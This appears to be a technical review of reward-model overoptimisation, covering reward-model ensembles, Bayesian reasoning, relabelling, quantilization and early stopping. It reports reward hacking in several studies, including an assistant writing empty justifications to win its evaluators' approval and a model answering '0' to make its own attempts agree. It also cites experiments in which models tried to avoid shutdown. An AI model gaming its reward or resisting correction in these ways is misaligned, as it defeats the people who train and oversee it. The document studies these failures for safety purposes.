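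error variance = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

The second formula leaves out the shared part of the error. If both parts have a variance of 0.5, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.6, and the average of a hundred has 0.505. Adding more judges never brings it below 0.5, which is the error variance for the average of two judges with fully independent errors of the same size.

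More elaborate calculations on the scores don't help detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge wrongly adds a point for a confident tone. Their scores would be the same if a confident tone really were worth a point. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any shared error that varies between answers, so detecting it requires outside information about quality or further assumptions.

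A stronger judge can supply the outside information, but its mistakes look like an error shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. The developer calculates the judges' errors against each measure separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Mistakes that occur in only one of the measures cancel out on average.

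### What reward-model ensembles detect

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. The members of each ensemble shared training data but had different random seeds. In the main runs, each member had 44 million parameters and the assistant had 1.4 billion. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

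"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested three ways of scoring responses with an ensemble of reward models: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-12,500 sampling, all three improved the final gold score over a typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The larger benefit with noisy labels is what we would expect if ensembles mainly counteract estimator error. With noisy labels, though, optimising the plain average still led to overoptimisation.

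Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, the variance between ensemble members almost tripled when the assistant optimised their average score. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. Adding a penalty for disagreement to the score limited that growth to about 20%. The optimiser was therefore moving towards answers the members disagreed on, and their disagreement was a useful warning.

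They then varied model size from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters with the data fixed, and varied the amount of data with model size fixed at 44 million parameters. This is the learning-curve design, with the gold score of optimised outputs as the measure. Ensembles added to the gains from larger models and more data. Even at 1.3 billion parameters, ensembles that used the lowest score or the penalty beat a single model, so errors that differ between seeds were still lowering the gold score at that size.

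Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead of a gold model's labels for two of their three tasks, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

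The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model, and 26% if they didn't. The picked summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a single draw according to the model that picked them, but only 1.68 points higher, about a quarter less, according to models with a different pretraining seed. At 220 million parameters the improvement was a fifth less, so using larger models did not remove the problem.

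Ensembles helped most when each member had its own pretrained model. In the test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a larger reward model scored the best-of-64 summaries above the original assistant's 85.3% of the time when a single model chose them, 87.3% when the ensemble members shared a pretrained model, and 90.0% when each member had its own. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles of separately pretrained models delayed overoptimisation but did not always prevent it. The table gives the larger model's scores for a dialogue assistant trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. A smaller penalty weight lets the assistant drift further.

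| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, shared pretrained model | Ensemble, separate pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimisation.

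Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected the optimised outputs and found patterns that every ensemble member rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers contained a list, among both those annotators preferred and those they rejected. After optimisation against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers contained one. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error. The researchers explain that an ensemble can be informative near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate its uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

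These shared errors may not be model insufficiency, because all the reward models for a task learned from the same labels and would also share any error due to accidents in that sample. Reward models trained on separate samples would help to settle this. In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, optimised an assistant against one and measured the results with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the assistant moved away from its starting point. The gap is a sign of estimator error, though its size may understate the problem because both models came from base models trained on the same text.

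### Agreement under stronger optimisation

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain from optimising a proxy carries over to the true reward if the proxy and the true reward are close on average over the starting model's answers. It also derives a rate at which averaging an ensemble of reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward. This supports using ensembles, but averaging can't remove an error that all the members share.

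*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes an experiment in which evaluators from different developers shared such errors. The evaluators were language models that judged whether an assistant's solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the assistant's reward increased with the probability they gave to "Yes". When the assistant was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The assistant had learned to write empty justifications and repeat its final answer, which made the evaluator more likely to agree. Adding evaluators from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

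Giving the evaluators the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that shared errors can't be found without outside information.

Agreement is also weaker evidence once somebody optimises for it, because the optimiser can create the agreement itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that earned a reward when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own attempts. After 846 training steps, it answered "0" to a question about a sugar solution and to another about a rotating wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct answers, but ending with "0" was an easy way to make all the attempts agree. The case is only an analogy for ensembles, because it involved repeated answers from one model rather than scores from separately fitted metrics.

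### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian decision-maker appears to avoid these problems by considering all possible goals at once. The argument that this protects against Goodhart effects goes as follows:

1. The decision-maker starts with a probability distribution, the prior, over the goals that might be the true one.
2. It updates the distribution by Bayes' rule as labels arrive. The result is the posterior.
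3. Its metric for each option is the option's average goal value under the posterior.
4. It chooses the option with the highest metric.
5. The true goal occurs with the probabilities in the prior, and the labels depend on it in the way the decision-maker assumes.

If all five premises hold, the chosen option's metric equals its average goal value, however many options there are. The metric already reflects everything the decision-maker has observed, so the fact that an option was chosen gives no further reason to expect disappointment. No other rule does better on average. The argument covers both extremal and regressional effects, because the posterior includes the chance that the goal collapses at x = 4.

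The fifth premise is very strong. People often replace it with realizability, which here means that the true goal has positive probability in the prior. Realizability gives some protection. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that the posterior probability of the truth is, on average, at least as high as its prior probability. For example, if two possibilities are equally likely and a signal is right 80% of the time, the probability of the truth rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.68. It is 0.8 when the signal is right, but a single wrong signal can still mislead by lowering it to 0.2.

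Without realizability, the posterior can concentrate on a false hypothesis. If the decision-maker considers only straight lines through the origin, then after 10,000 labels the posterior puts almost all its probability on values near 3.76 for the goal at x = 4, although the true value is −2.4. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if none of them is true. With normal noise, the closest line is the least-squares line, 0.94x. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that the posterior's width then generally doesn't match how much the estimate varies between samples, so it can misstate the estimator error too.

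Economists call the closest hypothesis the pseudo-true parameter. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) examines when a posterior concentrates around this parameter. It notes that when this happens, the best Bayesian decisions usually approach those of someone who treats the pseudo-true value as correct.

The posterior may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a typical imbalance of 100 between heads and tails gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one for one of the two false hypotheses. With more tosses, the odds will eventually favour the other hypothesis, and they will keep switching between the two forever. *Embedded Agency* lists such oscillation among the possible consequences of losing realizability,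 along with badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages.

*Embedded Agency* explains that a Bayesian still has one guarantee. Its total prediction loss, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior probability p by at most log(1/p). For a prior of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats over the whole sequence of observations. But the bound covers only the observations that actually occur. The decision-maker who considers only lines predicts the labels between −1 and 1 almost as well as anyone could, and still chooses x = 4, outside that range.

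### Whether a wider prior is enough

Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, claimed in an earlier version of its discussion of Goodhart's law that Bayesian reasoning beats the regressional mechanism, but he withdraws the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that a mixture of slightly wrong goals is itself a slightly wrong goal, so it is unclear why optimising it hard should be safe. Preventing predictable disappointment requires calibration, meaning that a learner corrects its estimates when they are systematically too high or too low. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration without realizability. Calibration is also of limited use against extremal effects, because a learner can't have corrected its estimates for values it has rarely seen.

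Demski also doubts that giving the true goal some weight is enough. Suppose it has a probability of 40%, and other goals share the remaining 60%. One option scores 0.55 on every goal, and another scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others, for a weighted average of 0.60. A weak optimiser that finds only the first option does reasonably well, but a stronger one finds the second and sacrifices the true goal. Demski concludes that only a probability above one half guarantees the true goal any consideration, though in practice plausible goals will overlap.

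Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal the post criticises, agrees that realizability is necessary. He thinks a decision-maker can achieve it by considering a large enough set of goals and defining the desired goal through a construction that always yields a member of that set. He also points out that the one-half threshold assumes the true goal has no steep losses. If the true goal assigned the second option −5 instead of 0, that option's average would be −1.4 and the decision-maker would reject it. Another commenter adds that a Bayesian could ask people for clarification whenever plausible goals disagree. Demski responds that the available evidence may eventually be unable to distinguish the remaining goals, and the optimiser will then optimise hard for whatever mixture is left.

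The curve example supports both sides. If the decision-maker's prior includes the cubic term, 10,000 labels are enough to find the peak almost exactly, so a wider prior can fix model insufficiency. But the prior might also allow the goal to drop suddenly by three points somewhere between x = 1 and the expected peak at x = 1.83. Moving to the peak gains 0.32 if there is no drop, so it is better than staying at x = 1 only if the probability of a drop is below about 11%. Labels between −1 and 1 contain no information about the drop unless the prior links it to the curve's shape there. Without such a link, a decision-maker who starts with a 5% probability of a drop will move and one who starts with 20% will stay, however many labels they collect from that range.

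*AISC team report*, a post from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, similarly argues that the best actions usually lie away from regions with plenty of data, so the decision-maker has to rely heavily on its prior there, and good priors are hard to specify. The reply to Demski therefore works in principle, but it moves the difficulty from choosing a model class to choosing a prior. If the prior wrongly gives some option a high value, a strong optimiser is likely to find it.

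### Where nothing has been labelled

No test that uses only existing labels can rule out errors in a region with no labels. For example, the goal with a three-point drop at x = 2 gives the same examples between −1 and 1 as the original curve, so any learning curve, measure of disagreement or posterior calculated from them is also the same. With 10,000 labels, cubic fits predict about 0.94 at x = 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.09. That prediction is accurate for the original curve but wrong by three points for the one with the drop.

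One new label at x = 2.5 would distinguish these two goals, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. It would not reveal a drop that begins at x = 3.5. An assistant's answers can be unusual in many ways, so the checks cannot be placed along a single line. Labelling the answers that the optimiser currently selects can catch the errors that matter now, but further optimisation can lead to answers unlike any of those.

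## What reduces each error, and whether optimisation must be limited

More labels from the training distribution reduce only estimator error, while a richer model class can reduce model insufficiency but needs more labels to fit. Coste and colleagues point out that enlarging a reward model is not always feasible, because reward models generally start from extensively pretrained language models.

### Labels on optimised outputs

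Labels reduce estimator error much more when they come from the region the optimiser moves towards. Suppose the developer fits a cubic to the curve G(x) = x − 0.1x³ with 100 labels between −1 and 1. Ten more labels at x = 4 reduce the standard error of the cubic coefficient from 0.066 to 0.0012, and the optimiser then finds the peak almost exactly. The same precision would take about 290,000 labels between −1 and 1.

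Because these labels come from a different distribution, they can also correct some errors that count as model insufficiency under the unlimited-data test, such as a large network's wrong predictions in a region missing from its training data. They can't make up for a model class that is too simple. Suppose the developer fits a line through the origin, labels whatever x the optimiser picks between −1 and 4, and refits using only the newest labels. The first line sends the optimiser to x = 4. Labels there give a slope of −0.6, which sends it to x = −1, and labels there give a slope of 0.9, which sends it back to 4. The optimiser never finds the peak at x = 1.83, because a sloping line is always highest at one end of the range. Keeping all the labels, in equal batches, only slows the cycle, so that the optimiser stays at −1 for eleven rounds before it returns to 4.

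However, even a line is good enough if the optimiser takes small steps. Suppose the developer adds an intercept, labels outcomes close to the current x, and limits each round's move to 0.5. The optimiser starts at x = 1, where the fitted slope is about 0.70. The slope falls to about 0.32 at x = 1.5 and −0.20 at x = 2, so the optimiser ends up moving back and forth between 1.5 and 2, where the goal is at least 1.16, close to its maximum of 1.22.

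Gao and colleagues analysed relabelling with their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β·log d). If the developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, retrains the reward model before each stage, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The improvement, β·d·log k, depends on β but not on α. Since Gao and colleagues associate α with regressional effects and β mostly with extremal ones, they predicted that relabelling would reduce the extremal effects but not the regressional ones. This prediction assumes that α stays constant. But a developer who keeps the old labels has more data in each round, which should also reduce the noise behind the regressional effect.

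Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested relabelling over four rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the assistant 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each round, the latest assistant wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimised an assistant against it. They compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data:

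- only the newest comparisons;
- a sample from all rounds so far, of the same size as one round's data;
- all comparisons so far.

In these experiments, every round restarted from the original assistant. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL with all three choices. The first two choices used no more comparisons than the first round had, so their improvement must have come from where the labels were. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, which suggests that estimator error was still limiting results with the smaller datasets. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but this doesn't settle Gao and colleagues' prediction, because reducing either effect would narrow the gap.

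Improvements became small after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's assistant instead of restarting. This is closer to the staged procedure in the formula, but it performed worst, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The first round had already optimised the assistant too far, and retraining the reward model did not undo the damage. The staged procedure might work better with shorter stages.

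### Disagreement-based regression

Least squares can pass over a good function in favour of one that concentrates its errors where the optimiser ends up. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression to avoid this misspecification amplification. The method compares each function f in the class with every other function g, but only on examples where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It picks the f that minimises

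max over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where the factor 1{…} is one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise.

In the earlier two-function example, where every label is a fair coin flip, the good function is off by 0.05 everywhere, and the bad one is exact except on the lowest 1% of inputs, where it is off by 0.49. Relative to the good function, the bad one's average squared error is lower by 0.00248 because of the 99% and higher by only 0.00238 because of the 1%, so least squares favours it. With τ = 0.15, the filter drops the 99%, where the two predictions are only 0.05 apart, and so removes the bad function's advantage. With 10,000 labels, about 100 fall in the remaining 1%, and the filtered comparison would pick the bad function only if more than 77 of those 100 coin flips came up 1. Least squares on all 10,000 labels picks it more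 than half the time.

The reasoning carries over to larger classes. Let g be a function that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever another function f differs from g by at least 2ε, f must be at least ε from the truth, so g is at least as close. With unlimited data, then, no rival can beat g on the examples that pass the filter. The examples that the filter drops matter little. With τ = 3ε, f is within 3ε of g on them and therefore within 4ε of the truth. If C is the largest density ratio, the average squared error after a shift is at most

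17ε² plus a term of order C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

C no longer multiplies the first term, model insufficiency. For ε = 0.05, that term is 0.0425 however strong the shift, whereas under least squares it can reach 0.25 when C is 100. The second term, estimator error, still grows with C, so the method is not a substitute for more data.

The method makes strong assumptions. The class must contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere, which rules out straight lines when x can go up to 4, and C must be finite. The threshold depends on ε, but Amortila and colleagues show how to choose it from the data. They also acknowledge that the method does not appear computationally tractable, because the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. For now, the method shows that amplification is avoidable in principle, but developers cannot use it to train a large reward model.

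### Pessimism

A developer who cannot improve the reward model can still use it more cautiously. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for a reward model whose average squared error on the starting model's answers is ε². Their results hold whether the error comes from too little data or too simple a model class.

They compare best-of-N with any better policy the developer might have wanted. Let D be that policy's average density ratio relative to the starting model, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most an amount of order

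D·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows because the average squared error on the chosen answers can be up to N times ε². With ε = 0.01 and D = 10, and ignoring constants, both terms are 0.17 at about 277 candidates. At 10,000 candidates the guarantee is useless because the second term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward.

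Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows with √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound is not merely loose. They also prove that for every N there is a problem in which best-of-N loses an amount of order ε^(2/3), although a better method could keep the loss to order ε. This happens because raising N finds better candidates but also makes best-of-N more likely to select one that the reward model overrates.

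Their alternative separates the two. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact solution when the penalty for drifting is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and one. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it is e^(score/β), which grows exponentially.

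The two penalties have very different effects on rare, overrated answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the starting model gives one answer once in ten billion tries, and the reward model scores that answer at 2.8 and everything else at zero. Under the KL penalty, the answer rises to about 99% of the output. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same β, it becomes 29 times as likely, or about three in a billion. The chi-squared penalty would limit a rare answer just as much if it really deserved its 2.8.

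In practice, the method draws N answers to estimate λ, then goes through a second batch and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. With the right β, its loss is at most of order √(D·ε²), which is within a constant factor of the lower limit for any method. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however many candidates the developer adds, although performance that starts above the guaranteed level can decline towards it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

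The ideal β is √(ε²/D), and a developer will often know neither ε nor D. The method also takes more computation. In the example with ε = 0.01 and D = 10, it needs about 3,300 candidates, again ignoring constants.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of outcomes that its designer trusts, ranks the outcomes by the metric, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed form for this rule. Apart from ties at the threshold, an outcome with base probability P(x) gets probability P(x)/q if it is in the top fraction, and zero otherwise.

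No outcome therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the expected value of any non-negative cost grows by at most the same factor. For example, suppose the base distribution causes a million-dollar accident once in ten million decisions, an average of 10 cents per decision. With q = 1%, the expected cost is at most $10, and with q = 0.01% it is at most $1,000. This bound holds even if the metric ranks every accident highest, so it covers both estimator error and model insufficiency. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random choice from a large enough share of the heap will probably miss the rotten apple, even if nobody knows which one it is.

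Best-of-100 has the same cap on the density ratio as a quantilizer with q = 1%, so the same bound on costs applies. In both cases, the protection depends on the base distribution. If the designer uses values of x spread evenly between −1 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 10% and the straight-line metric picks x between 0.8 and 1, where the goal averages 0.83. This is safe, but it can never reach the peak. If the base is spread evenly between −1 and 4, the quantilizer picks x between 3.5 and 4, where the goal averages −1.55, compared with 0.23 under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from.

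Choosing q is also difficult. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) take their quantilizing agent's threshold as given and leave open whether an agent could set it as it learns. The bound weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 10%, a particular sequence of ten can become up to ten billion times as likely.

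### Early stopping

A developer can stop optimising before the goal could start to fall, instead of capping the density ratio. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a linear function of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then along that face. Moving along a face can lower the goal reward even if the proxy and the goal point in similar directions.

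Suppose the developer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at an angle of at most φ + θ to the goal, so it cannot reduce the goal if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. Equivalently, the developer can stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. This threshold is 17% of the maximum if θ is 10 degrees, 50% if it is 30 degrees, and 87% if it is 60 degrees.

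Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any goal within the angle θ could fall, although most such goals would still be rising.

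If the developer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by comparing the proxy with an expensive but accurate evaluation such as expert judgement. Low average error in training does not guarantee a small θ, because θ also depends on the rewards for actions that are rare or absent in the training data. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the rule as a signal to collect more information about the goal, so it could be used to time the next round of relabelling.

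### A KL budget set by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of log(pM), which also limits optimisation pressure but addresses only estimator error. With 100,000 comparisons (M) and 1% of answers suiting a given prompt (p), the budget is 6.9 nats, about the KL divergence of best-of-2,700 sampling. Their experiments tested how the best achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons, but did not test whether optimisation should stop at this budget.

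The results on iterated training suggest that the rule doesn't transfer directly to ordinary reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues' first proxies were trained on 1,000 comparisons, for which the rule allows at most 6.9 nats of KL even if every answer suits every prompt, but the gold score did not drop below zero until about 200 nats. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than best-of-N, so a KL limit that suits best-of-N can be far too low for reinforcement learning.

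### The argument for a principled limit

These methods all leave the developer to decide how much optimisation to allow. Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI a limit is necessary. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are never all zero, so a trained system never exactly satisfies its objective. The objective is never exactly what its developer wants either.
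2. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that make the goal collapse under strong optimisation.
3. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
4. Past that point, a capable system that acts on its own would tend to resist correction, so the loss of control could be irreversible.
5. Developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems.

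The first step is almost certainly true, but it implies little by itself. A metric can be inexact everywhere and still be within ε of the goal, in which case optimising it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best possible.

Maier and colleagues' best reply is that nobody has such a uniform bound for a general-purpose system. Training controls average error, and they argue that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This seems right for open-ended tasks such as giving advice. It is less convincing for narrow ones, such as finding a proof that an exact checker accepts, provided that a valid proof is all the developer wants. But the lack of a bound means only that collapse is possible.

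### Whether collapse is the default

The second step is correct about the evidence a developer has before optimising, since existing labels can't rule out a collapse in a region that has no labels. But a developer who relabels in stages has new labels for every completed stage, so only the later stages remain unknown.

Maier and colleagues' stronger claim, that a falling goal is the plausible default, relies on the theorems about heavy-tailed discrepancies, which they acknowledge cover only specific families of distributions. The candidates in their version are whole trained models instead of single answers, so the relevant tail is that of the discrepancy across all the models training might produce. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of scores for individual answers are little evidence about that tail. Karwowski and colleagues' 19.3% is some evidence against this default, though the figure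 depends on which environments and rewards they sampled.

### Whether the breaking point must be known in advance

Researchers can sometimes forecast the point where further optimisation starts to reduce performance on the goal, since Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula stayed accurate well beyond the data they used to choose it. But they measured the goal with a gold model, which developers outside the laboratory don't have.

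Such a developer can still measure the goal as optimisation proceeds and turn back when the goal falls. With ten labels at x = 2 and ten at x = 2.5, the average goes from about 1.20 to 0.94, and the difference has a standard error of only 0.045, so the developer would notice the decline and return to x = 2 with little harm done. The developer needs to know the breaking point in advance only if the first step past it does serious damage, or if the labels stop showing what the system is doing. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to worry about the second possibility, since adversaries that arise from a system's own optimisation appear only once the optimisation is powerful enough.

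The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth step. Maier and colleagues argue that systems optimised for many tasks will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because this helps with almost any goal, and that they will resist controls that interfere. They cite controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down, as well as critics who dispute that such behaviour is inevitable. Knowing whether a metric's errors come from its class or its data doesn't settle this dispute. Watching for a decline is too risky if the fourth step is right, but relabelling in small stages may be enough for many systems if it is wrong.

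### Where a limit would go

Maier and colleagues suggest that developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting a model's capacity so that it cannot be optimised further. Stopping early is hard to reconcile with their third step, because nobody can tell how large the margin is without knowing where the breaking point is. Restricting capacity could backfire if developers applied it to the reward model, since smaller reward models allowed less optimisation before the gold score declined.

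Quantilization fits their argument better, because the designer doesn't need to know the breaking point. The designer needs only a base distribution of actions that cause little harm on average. Even this is hard to establish when disasters are rare. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million decisions, the designer would have to observe about three million decisions without one.

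Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on the amount of optimisation to be worthwhile, because they would restrict a system's planning and execution generally. It also discusses limiting the planning horizon by training a system without updates based on outcomes beyond a certain time. According to the report, this avoids optimising over long horizons without hindering performance over shorter ones.

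Early stopping sacrificed 10% to 44% of reward, which supports this objection. But a limit loses something only if further optimisation would have helped. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, optimisation pressure beyond what the data support adds nothing, so stopping there loses nothing. For a developer with the straight-line metric, stopping at x = 1 gives up 0.32 of the achievable goal, compared with 3.62 if the optimiser runs to x = 4.
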